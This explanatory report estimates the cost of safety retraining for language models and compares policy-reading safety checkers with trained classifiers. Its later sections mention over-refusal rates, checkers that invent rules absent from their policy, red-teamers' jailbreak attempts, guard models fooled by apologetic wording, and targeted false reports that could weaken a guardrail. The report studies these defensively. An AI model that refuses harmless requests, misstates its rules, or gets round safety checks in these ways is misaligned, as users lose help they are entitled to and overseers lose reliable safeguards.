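An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when kept busy. At that rate, the run takes 3.5 million chip-seconds, or about 970 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) assumes a price of $2 an hour for an H100, so the run costs about $1,900. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the reinforcement learning adds about 0.02% to the pretraining compute.

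A billion tokens is plenty for short answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained its chat models for at most 400 steps of 512 answers each. At 234 tokens per answer, the average in Meta's comparison data, that is at most about 48 million tokens. Models that reason before answering write much more. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes reasoning training in Cantonese, reports that one model averaged about 3,700 tokens per attempt. At that length, a billion tokens would cover only about 270,000 attempts.

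### Why real runs cost more

The formula assumes that the chips are always busy, but they often wait. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. Generation accounts for only a tenth of the operations in the formula, but it took 81% of the time in each step for the smaller model in *CantoneseLLM v2* and 87% for the larger one. A few attempts by the larger model ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, and waiting for them took most of the time.

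Some runs also fail. The main reinforcement-learning stage for the two Cantonese models used 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed attempts used another 775. Engineering mistakes can be just as wasteful. At Meta, generation ran about 20 times too slowly until engineers gathered the model's parameters on each machine before generation began.

*Glasseek* (2026) allows a rough comparison with the formula. It describes a 9-billion-parameter model that learned to search for information through reinforcement learning, which took 12,800 attempts and about 1,536 GPU-hours. Even if every attempt had filled the 131,072 tokens allowed in the earlier supervised stage, the formula would give only 210 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the actual figure. Part of the gap may come from waiting for search results, which most safety training wouldn't involve.

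Very large models need much more compute. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one reinforcement-learning step on DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, used 512 chips for about 50 minutes, or about 427 chip-hours. At that rate, 400 steps would take about 171,000 chip-hours.

### Post-training compared with pretraining

InstructGPT is the classic evidence that post-training takes little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, so the reinforcement learning took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, or 3,600 GPU-hours at the rate assumed for the H100.

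Later models vary widely:

| Model | Post-training | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 64.9 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | About 5.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | About 9 days | About 19% of the time |

The second figure, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is low partly because it leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 models, from which the model learned reasoning. DeepSeek later gave the $294,000 figure for R1 in a Nature paper, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this excludes the cost of the underlying V3 model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts V3's pretraining at about $5.3 million.

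Ettinger and colleagues spent nine days post-training Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s, partly because they ran each stage several times to find good settings. That comes to about 221,000 GPU-hours, or $440,000, which is over 200 times the cost of the 70-billion-parameter example, even though the model is less than half the size.

Most of this computing did not go into safety. Developers now use post-training to teach reasoning, coding and tool use, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's performance partly to scaling up post-training. These totals indicate how much computing a safety change requires only if the developer must also repeat all the other training.

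### Labels and repeated rounds

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, covering helpfulness and safety. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all of them once would take about 660 GPU-hours, or $1,300, by the same arithmetic. The labels must have cost far more, because for each comparison an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and recorded how much better one was. Even at two minutes per comparison and $9 an hour, both invented figures, the wages would come to about $425,000.

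Many safety comparisons also give little information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. In Meta's safety data, only 18% of comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. Pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe can still teach the reward model which answer is better or less harmful, but a developer that needs examples on either side of a new boundary may have to pay for several comparisons to get each mixed pair.

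The annotators delivered their work in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It could not collect all the labels at the start because the reward model needed fresh comparisons from each version before Meta trained the next.

*Safe RLHF* describes three rounds of safety retraining on a 7-billion-parameter language model. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected new labels, trained a reward model and a separate model of harm, and then did reinforcement learning. The language model soon handled most of the existing safety prompts, so from the second round onwards researchers attacked it to find new ones. The share of harmful answers on their test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

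The model of harm was as large as the model being trained, so it adds at least 2N operations per token. At this size, a billion tokens would still take only about 107 GPU-hours, or a little over $200. The project's 70 annotators earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, so one full-time week for all of them would cost between $19,700 and $25,500 in wages. The researchers called the financial costs of their work substantial but did not break them down.

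The researchers also had to screen annotators and check their labels. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the initial test. The researchers then reviewed at least 10% of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. At times they met daily with the annotation company's quality-control team.

A related dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, spreads the cost over many users. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had 28 full-time annotators work with AI to produce 166,800 preference records and safety labels for 265,000 answers. The annotators earned an average of $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. Other developers can reuse the labels if their written policies are similar. The labels probably don't cover newly discovered risks, and the researchers note that legal, medical and financial uses need labels from specialists.

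### The case that retraining is expensive

The $1,900 estimate covers one successful run on new safety prompts alone, but developers rarely train only on safety. In OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, human safety ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. A developer who retrains the reward model from the beginning has to process the other 99% again. Similarly, if safety examples are 1% of the language model's training mixture, the computing for rerunning the whole mixture costs 100 times as much as for the safety part alone.

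A developer can avoid this by continuing from the finished model with only the new examples, but that may damage what the model learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, it did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, and at translating French into English. Mixing in training on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these losses but did not eliminate them, and the researchers warned that the added text could reinforce unwanted behaviour it contained. The 60 petaflop/s-days include this added training.

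Forgetting can also affect skills that nobody thought to test. The third version of Llama 2's chat model learned only from answers written by the second version, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and said this fixed the problem. Meta published no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the InstructGPT results.

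Later updates can also weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues' Llama chat model, for example, became much less safe after training on harmless summaries. A company might therefore have to repair old safeguards after an update unrelated to safety. These experiments used older models, and commercial developers have since had years to improve their methods. GPT-5.1 Instant did lose some of the October gains, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether forgetting was the cause.

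Retraining could weaken any skill, so the developer has to test the whole model again. Automatic tests don't need much computing. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes 100,000 answers of 500 tokens and a grader of the same size reads them, the two use about 10 GPU-hours. Human judgement is slower. Meta compared its models with others on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three people judging each comparison. To save money, it used reward models to choose between candidate versions and had people confirm only the major ones. It also had both the old and the new model write answers for the next batch of comparisons, which let it check for lost skills without collecting extra judgements.

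For small organisations, the number of chips needed at once can matter more than the total cost. Ji and colleagues could train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a single machine with eight GPUs, but they note that larger models need far more. A university group might be able to pay for a few hundred chip-hours but have no access to the 512 connected chips that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed for a single step.

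Each model in service adds to the cost of a round of safety retraining. The cost of reinforcement learning scales with the number of parameters, so training a model with 8 billion parameters costs about a ninth as much as training one with 70 billion, but testing the smaller model takes nearly as much human work.

### When people cost more than chips

Whether labour or computing dominates depends mainly on who does the labelling and how much of the training has to be repeated. Suppose that a developer adds a new risk to a finished model with 70 billion parameters. It buys 10,000 comparisons and has three people judge each of 4,000 test answers, with every judgement taking five minutes. The reward model trains again on a collection as large as Meta's, and reinforcement learning costs seven times as much as the formula predicts, roughly the gap found for Glasseek. The wages and times are invented:

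| Part of the round | Crowdworkers at $9 an hour | Clinicians at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling comparisons | $7,500 | $83,000 |
| Judging test answers | $9,000 | $100,000 |
| Training the reward model | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Reinforcement learning | $13,600 | $13,600 |

People cost about as much as computing if they are crowdworkers, and 12 times as much if they are clinicians. But if the developer had to repeat all the post-training, at a cost like Olmo 3's $440,000, computing would be the larger expense even with clinicians. The table leaves out the cost of the experts who write the policy and settle disagreements. OpenAI hasn't said how much it spent on the clinicians who worked on its October update.

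Industry-wide estimates point in the same direction but are less reliable. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as computing for the leading models. They added up the main labelling companies' revenue, whatever the labels were for, but counted computing costs only for the final training runs of top models. Including failed runs and experiments would raise the computing cost, perhaps by a lot.

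They also compare labeling and computing costs for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human labels would have cost $14 million. MiniMax didn't report what it spent on data, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed price. Labels would cost more than the computing if they averaged over $3.57 each, which pays for 24 minutes of a crowdworker's time at $9 an hour or about two minutes of a clinician's at $100 an hour.

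The labelling market is large. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, one of the main labelling companies, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that AI companies spend roughly $7 billion a year with data vendors. Neither source gives a separate figure for safety training.

Delay is harder to measure in dollars but may matter more when people are already being harmed. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops AI models, bought preference data that arrived in weekly batches over six weeks. The team used the first weeks for calibration and hoped to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. By comparison, the reinforcement learning in the table would take about 13 hours on 512 chips. More chips would not have shortened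 the three rounds of *Safe RLHF* by much either, because the researchers needed each round's model to find the prompts for the next.

### Cheaper ways to retrain

Labels are often the larger cost, so using fewer of them brings some of the biggest savings. Rule-based rewards needed only 518 hand-labelled answers. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, following guidelines and examples from the researchers. This is cheaper than paying people to write prompts, but model-written prompts may leave out the unusual requests that make a new risk hard to catch.

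Direct preference optimisation needs less computing than reinforcement learning because it uses only the model in training and the starting model, and it learns from answers that already exist. It takes about 8N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, with 6N for training and 2N for the starting model. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6 GPU-hours to train on 10,000 pairs of 800-token examples. However, the developer gives up the main advantage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers during training and can be corrected for mistakes that the labelled pairs don't contain.

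A company with several models can also use one model's answers to train the others. For part of Llama 2's training, Meta had only the largest model write several answers to each prompt, selected the best with a reward model, and trained the smaller models on those selected answers. Meta left the effect on the smaller models for later study, so any loss in quality is unknown.

Another approach leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common version, a large table of parameters W becomes:

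W′ = W + BA

B and A are much smaller tables than W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

The saving in operations is much smaller than that. The program still runs the full model and only skips calculating how the original parameters should change. That removes about 2N of the 6N operations per token, so using adapters for both the model in training and the value model would cut the total from 20NT to about 16NT. The saving in memory is larger. Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, while an unchanged parameter needs only 2, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes for full training and little more than 140 with an adapter. That could let an organisation with one or two machines do the work. The developer can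 also remove the adapter and get the old model back exactly, which helps if testing shows that the model has lost a skill.

An adapter can make only limited changes, so it may not learn everything that full retraining would. When Zong and colleagues gave a hybrid model only the safety-trained MLP parameters, it refused far fewer harmful prompts than the fully trained model. Those parameters had not been trained to work with the rest of the hybrid, so a purpose-built adapter might do much better. The developer would still have to test the adapted model against a fully retrained one at least once, using the same tests, to know how much less safe it was.

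Diagnosing training problems on a smaller version of a model can reduce the compute used by failed runs. The researchers who measured DeepSeek-V3.2's step time built such a version by removing most of the model's experts, which are interchangeable blocks, only a few of which process each token. This reduced a training step from 427 chip-hours to 12.8. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reduced versions reproduced the main trends in reward and KL divergence, but the version with 32 experts strayed further from the original than the one with 64. A developer could use a reduced model to find out why a run fails, but would still have to train and test the full model before release.

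## Safety rules read at the time of use instead of trained in

Retraining, even with an adapter, takes effect only after the developer has prepared data, run the training and tested the result. A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and give a second model written safety rules to check messages and answers against. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and modify. They use the same approach as Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI had built for its own products.

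### A written policy in place of labels

Most safety classifiers learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which people collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts, label them according to a written policy and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, because it is never given the policy. Changing the rule therefore requires new labels and another round of training.

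gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a written policy and the content to check, which can be a message, an answer or a whole conversation. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. To change a rule, the developer edits the text, and the next check uses the new wording.

Some annotators favoured the US hotline number. To learn to catch this mistake, a conventional classifier would need many examples of answers that are wrong only because of the number. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer could add one sentence saying that an answer should not give a country's crisis line unless the conversation shows that the user is there.

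The checking model still needs to be trained to apply policies in general. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for verdicts that matched those of human experts. Deliberative alignment instead trains the chatbot itself on a particular written policy.

OpenAI says it can update the rules for Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it doesn't say how long either takes. When it releases a new model, it often begins with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns which risks arise in practice.

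Developers can also share rules as text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. The first six cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). OpenAI intends them as a starting point and does not guarantee they will keep teenagers safe.

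### A fast classifier before a slow one

A model that reasons before each verdict is too slow and expensive to run on all content. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, like those in its Moderation API, to flag content on the subject. Safety Reasoner then assigns the flagged content to a category in a detailed guide, and the category helps determine how the product should respond.

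The fast classifier needs high sensitivity because anything it misses never reaches the reasoning model. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the earlier prevalence example, the detector flagged 10,490 of a million messages, including 495 of the 500 that showed signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose that the reasoning model then confirms 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, both invented figures:

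| | Messages flagged | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast classifier | 10,490 | 495 | 5% |
| After the reasoning model | 670 | 470 | 70% |

The second step removes 98% of the false alarms but misses 25 more real cases. The whole system now finds 94% of the real cases, a lower rate than either model achieves on its own. At a billion messages a day, it would still wrongly flag about 200,000 harmless ones.

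The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true of messages such as those written in a private code.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait for an answer. The company can still intervene when the verdict arrives, but by then the user may have read the answer.

### What the checks cost

As an illustration, suppose that a service handles a billion messages a day, that the reasoning model checks 1% of them, and that each check costs $0.0005. The yearly cost is:

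1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × $0.0005 × 365 = $1.825 million

That is about nine times the cost of the retraining round with clinicians in the earlier example. Checking every message would cost $182.5 million. The cost depends on traffic, not on how often the rules change, so a company that rarely changes its rules could pay less by training them in. A small product with 100,000 messages a day could check every one at the same price per message for about $18,000 a year.

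Long conversations can increase the computation needed for checking. Suppose a user and a chatbot each write 100 tokens per turn for 200 turns. A checking model that reads only the latest exchange each time processes 40,000 tokens in total, but it can't use a warning sign from an hour before. If it rereads the whole conversation at every turn, it processes about 4 million tokens, although software that stores earlier calculations can avoid much of that work.

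OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. If the total covers everything needed to run the product, safety reasoning increased the product's computing by as much as 19%. OpenAI doesn't define the total or name the launches. It also says it uses relatively large amounts of computing early on, so the figure may not describe a mature product.

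The main advantage of keeping rules outside the model is therefore that developers can change them quickly, though this approach may well cost more. The speed can justify the extra cost when a new danger has just appeared and nobody yet has enough examples to train a classifier. Developers should still test a new rule on labelled cases before relying on it, but testing takes far fewer labels than training.

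### OpenAI's accuracy figures

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on three tests. In the first, each model receives several policies at once and has to classify a text correctly under all of them. The second uses moderation examples that OpenAI published in 2022. The third, ToxicChat, uses real questions that users asked an open-source chatbot. Scores on the last two are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

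| Model | Several policies, all correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show the general models that OpenAI turned into the safeguard models. Training in policy labelling raised the larger model's score on the first test by almost 14 points. Even Safety Reasoner got every policy right only about half the time, but that standard is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

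OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and the company suggests training one for more complex risks. The table includes no such classifier, so it doesn't show how large the difference in accuracy is. Second, the model's reasoning takes so much time and computing power that checking all of a platform's content is difficult.

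*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compares safety classifiers on eight collections of examples. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads the rules at the time of use, had an average F1 of 0.78. WildGuard, which was trained on labelled conversations, averaged 0.84, while Meta's Llama Guard 4, also trained on labels, averaged 0.75. Training on labels can therefore give better results than reading the rules, but it doesn't always.

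In the same comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of only 0.32 on a sample from ToxicChat, while OpenAI reports 79.9%. The two teams used different samples and may have asked the model to judge different things. Their prompts also differed, since OpenAI wrote a short one for the test and Suleymanov and colleagues used one based on an industry standard for AI safety. The performance of a model that reads its rules is limited by how well those rules match the cases someone wants it to catch.

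Developers can read the model's reasoning to see why it reached a verdict, which they can't do with a conventional classifier. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including rules that are not in the policy.

### Rules the model has never seen

A classifier with fixed categories can miss harm that falls outside them. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to live unnoticed in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent. Google's ShieldGemma let the request through because it fell under none of the four categories the model was trained on (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material).

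RSafe, a checking model from Zheng and colleagues, has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 10,000 public examples to reason about whatever safety categories its instructions list. On a collection it hadn't trained on, its F1 score was 0.772 with its usual categories and 0.823 with the collection's own, without retraining between the two tests. The researchers acknowledge that this gain depends on someone knowing which categories to list.

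Real written policies also contain exceptions and conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply them, using 1,000 conversations from ten areas such as fraud, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model must name every rule the conversation breaks. The policies contain 61,699 distinct rules in total.

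At the first level, a policy has about 16 rules that the model can judge separately. For example, a chatbot that discusses the use of someone's social media posts might have to say that it isn't giving legal advice. The second level adds rules that change the effect of others, such as one that replaces one requirement with another when the user faces a deadline. The third level expresses the rules in an invented framework with its own terms, so the model can't rely on ideas about safety from its training.

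The table shows how often two models named exactly the right set of rules. In half the tests, the model read the whole policy. In the others, it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already arranged.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
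| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The smaller specialised model failed almost completely on a policy with exceptions when it had to read the whole text, but did far better when the rules were separated. It mainly has trouble combining rules, not understanding each one. A developer could therefore gain accuracy by splitting up the policy, but at the second level that takes about 29 checks per conversation. If each check cost as much as the single check in the earlier example, the yearly bill would rise from $1.8 million to about $53 million.

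GPT-5.5 probably judges individual rules better than its scores suggest. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right only 52% of the time. A guardrail that only has to block an answer can succeed by finding just one of several violations. A guardrail needs to find every violation when different violations call for different responses, such as when one rule concerns method details and another concerns the tone of a reply to someone in distress.

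The errors often came from matching words without checking how they were used in the conversation. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a statement when it had rejected the statement or attributed it to someone else. At the second level, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the cases, which the scores exclude.

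Language models wrote the conversations and policies and chose the correct labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled, but some of the apparent failures could still be faults in the test. The invented frameworks are also stranger than a real company's rules. Zhang and colleagues use them to isolate one skill, and the scores of 13% or less don't predict how often a checking model would fail on an ordinary update to a policy on self-harm.

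### Debates and user reports

Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard to make a checking model follow the written policy. For each answer under review, the system retrieves relevant passages of the policy. One language model uses these passages to write arguments that the answer is dangerous, and another writes arguments that it is acceptable. After two rounds, a third model rates both the rule violation and the practical danger from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

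To test adaptation, the researchers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also classified 90 correctly, and its general base model classified 86. CourtGuard's debate therefore gave no measurable advantage over a single model trained to read policies, and that model's four-edit lead over its base model could be chance.

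In another test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases (93.9%). The expert reviewed the system's verdicts and reasoning without first deciding the cases independently, which may have raised the agreement. CourtGuard is slower than a single check because each debate takes at least five calls to a language model.

Both gpt-oss-safeguard and CourtGuard need a person to write the new rule. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tried to derive rules from users' reports of mistakes without changing the guardrail's parameters. A language model turns the reports into general rules, such as allowing people to share public information. When similar cases need different verdicts, it writes narrower rules. For example, colleagues may share routine information, but may share a client's insurance details only when there is a clear need.

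A rule based on one report could easily be wrong, so LiSA delays using a general rule until enough cases support it. If s cases have supported a rule and c have contradicted it, the system calculates:

confidence = the δ-quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution

The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be, given the evidence so far, and the δ-quantile is a cautious estimate of that accuracy, near the lower end of the distribution. When no case has contradicted the rule, the formula reduces to δ^(1/(s + 1)). With δ set at 10%, for example, one supporting case gives a confidence of 32%, ten give 81% and thirty give 93%. Simple accuracy would be 100% in all three situations. A developer can also require more evidence for rules that allow something than for rules that refuse it.

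Kim and colleagues simulated days of use with examples from three collections on privacy and harmful actions by AI agents. The guardrail's average F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the reports, the average F1 still reached 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence requirement.

The simulation included reports of the guardrail's mistakes regardless of who benefited from them. In real use, a person who asks for dangerous information and gets it has no reason to complain, so most reports would come from people whom the guardrail had wrongly refused. Rules derived from those reports could make the guardrail too permissive. The simulation's mislabelled reports were also random, whereas a group trying to weaken a particular rule would target that rule with its false reports.

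### Anthropic's trained classifiers

Anthropic also starts from written rules, but uses them to create training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model wrote examples from a list of what Claude may and may not help with. The list permits help with college chemistry, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic then trained classifiers on these examples. Adding a rule requires new examples and retraining the classifiers, but Claude itself doesn't change and people don't have to label thousands of texts.

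The first version used one classifier for users' messages and another for Claude's answers. It increased compute use by 23.7% and caused 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's app, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that reads each answer together with the message that prompted it, which makes some dangerous answers easier to recognise. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but initially increased computing by 50%. Anthropic reduced the computing needed by adding a first check called a linear probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of the internal numbers that Claude already computes, so it adds almost no work. It sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the decision on those exchanges combines both scores.

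| System | Added computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 points more, in a sample of 5,000 conversations |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% of harmless requests, in a month of Sonnet 4.5 use |

Anthropic calls the change an 87% drop in refusals, but the two rates come from different models and were measured in different ways. The 1% is also Anthropic's estimate for the traffic of an older model, Claude Opus 4.0. The general direction is hardly in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that the final system needs only a fortieth as much computing as the single large classifier they started from.

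People hired to break the successor made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all the dangerous questions in the test. This is much stronger evidence of protection than any published for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it concerns a narrow danger. Rules about chemical and biological weapons change slowly, and a single failure could be catastrophic, so a company has good reason to spend weeks training a classifier for them. Rules about emotional reliance have changed more quickly and leave more room for disagreement, so a policy that people can edit suits them better.

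The 1% doesn't show that Anthropic's approach uses one-sixteenth as much computing as OpenAI's either. OpenAI's 16% is a share of total computing in launches that may have involved checks on many subjects, including images and video.

### Guard models misled by refusals

A safety classifier, like a reward model, can learn the wrong feature from correct labels. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found an example in the training data of guard models, which are language models used as safety classifiers. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating the wording of a refusal as proof of safety.

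Some answers apologise and then give the dangerous information anyway. To measure whether guard models miss these, researchers tested nine models from six families on harmful answers from two public tests. They compared each model's verdicts on the same harmful content with and without refusal wording. On one test with 282 harmful answers, the share that a model flagged without refusal wording but let through with it ranged from about 5% to 38%. For the most affected model, neutral wording had the same effect on less than 1% of answers.

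The two guard models that did best were trained on data with more varied safe answers, including explanations of the danger and offers of other help. They failed about 5% of the time, hardly more than with neutral wording. Smaller models were generally easier to mislead than larger ones of the same family, which is a concern for systems that use a small classifier to decide what a larger model will review.

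One of the affected guard models reasons step by step before giving its verdict, and it still made the mistake on 16% of the answers. Feng and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so their study doesn't show whether reading a written policy would help.

Suppressing a small number of internal components associated with the mistake reduced the average failure rate of seven guard models from 16.39% to 3.44% without retraining, and had little effect on ordinary accuracy. As with the refusal direction in chat models, a developer can make this repair only with access to a model's internal numbers.

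### What an outside check cannot teach

A checking model can block a bad answer, but it doesn't supply a good one. Suppose a developer adds the rule about hotline numbers, and the chatbot then writes a kind, thoughtful reply that contains a US number. If the check blocks the whole reply and the product shows a stock message instead, the person loses the kind words along with the wrong number. The developer could instead have the chatbot try again with an explanation of the fault, or send the conversation to another model, but the quality of the new reply depends on how whichever model writes it was trained. The chatbot will probably keep making the same mistake until the developer retrains it.

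OpenAI's tests suggest that training a model to judge answers doesn't teach it to write safe ones. The company advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but tested it as one because anyone can download it. On difficult conversations in which users expressed an intention to harm themselves, the 120b model had a not_unsafe score of 0.864, lower than the 0.950 of the general model it was made from. On requests for self-harm instructions, the scores were 0.831 and 0.910. The smaller model also scored lower than its general counterpart on both tests.

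These scores don't show whether the replies were also colder or less helpful. A check with a rule about tone could identify a cold reply, and Safety Reasoner's categories can help a product choose between several kinds of response. But neither trains the chatbot to respond to someone who says hotlines have never helped.
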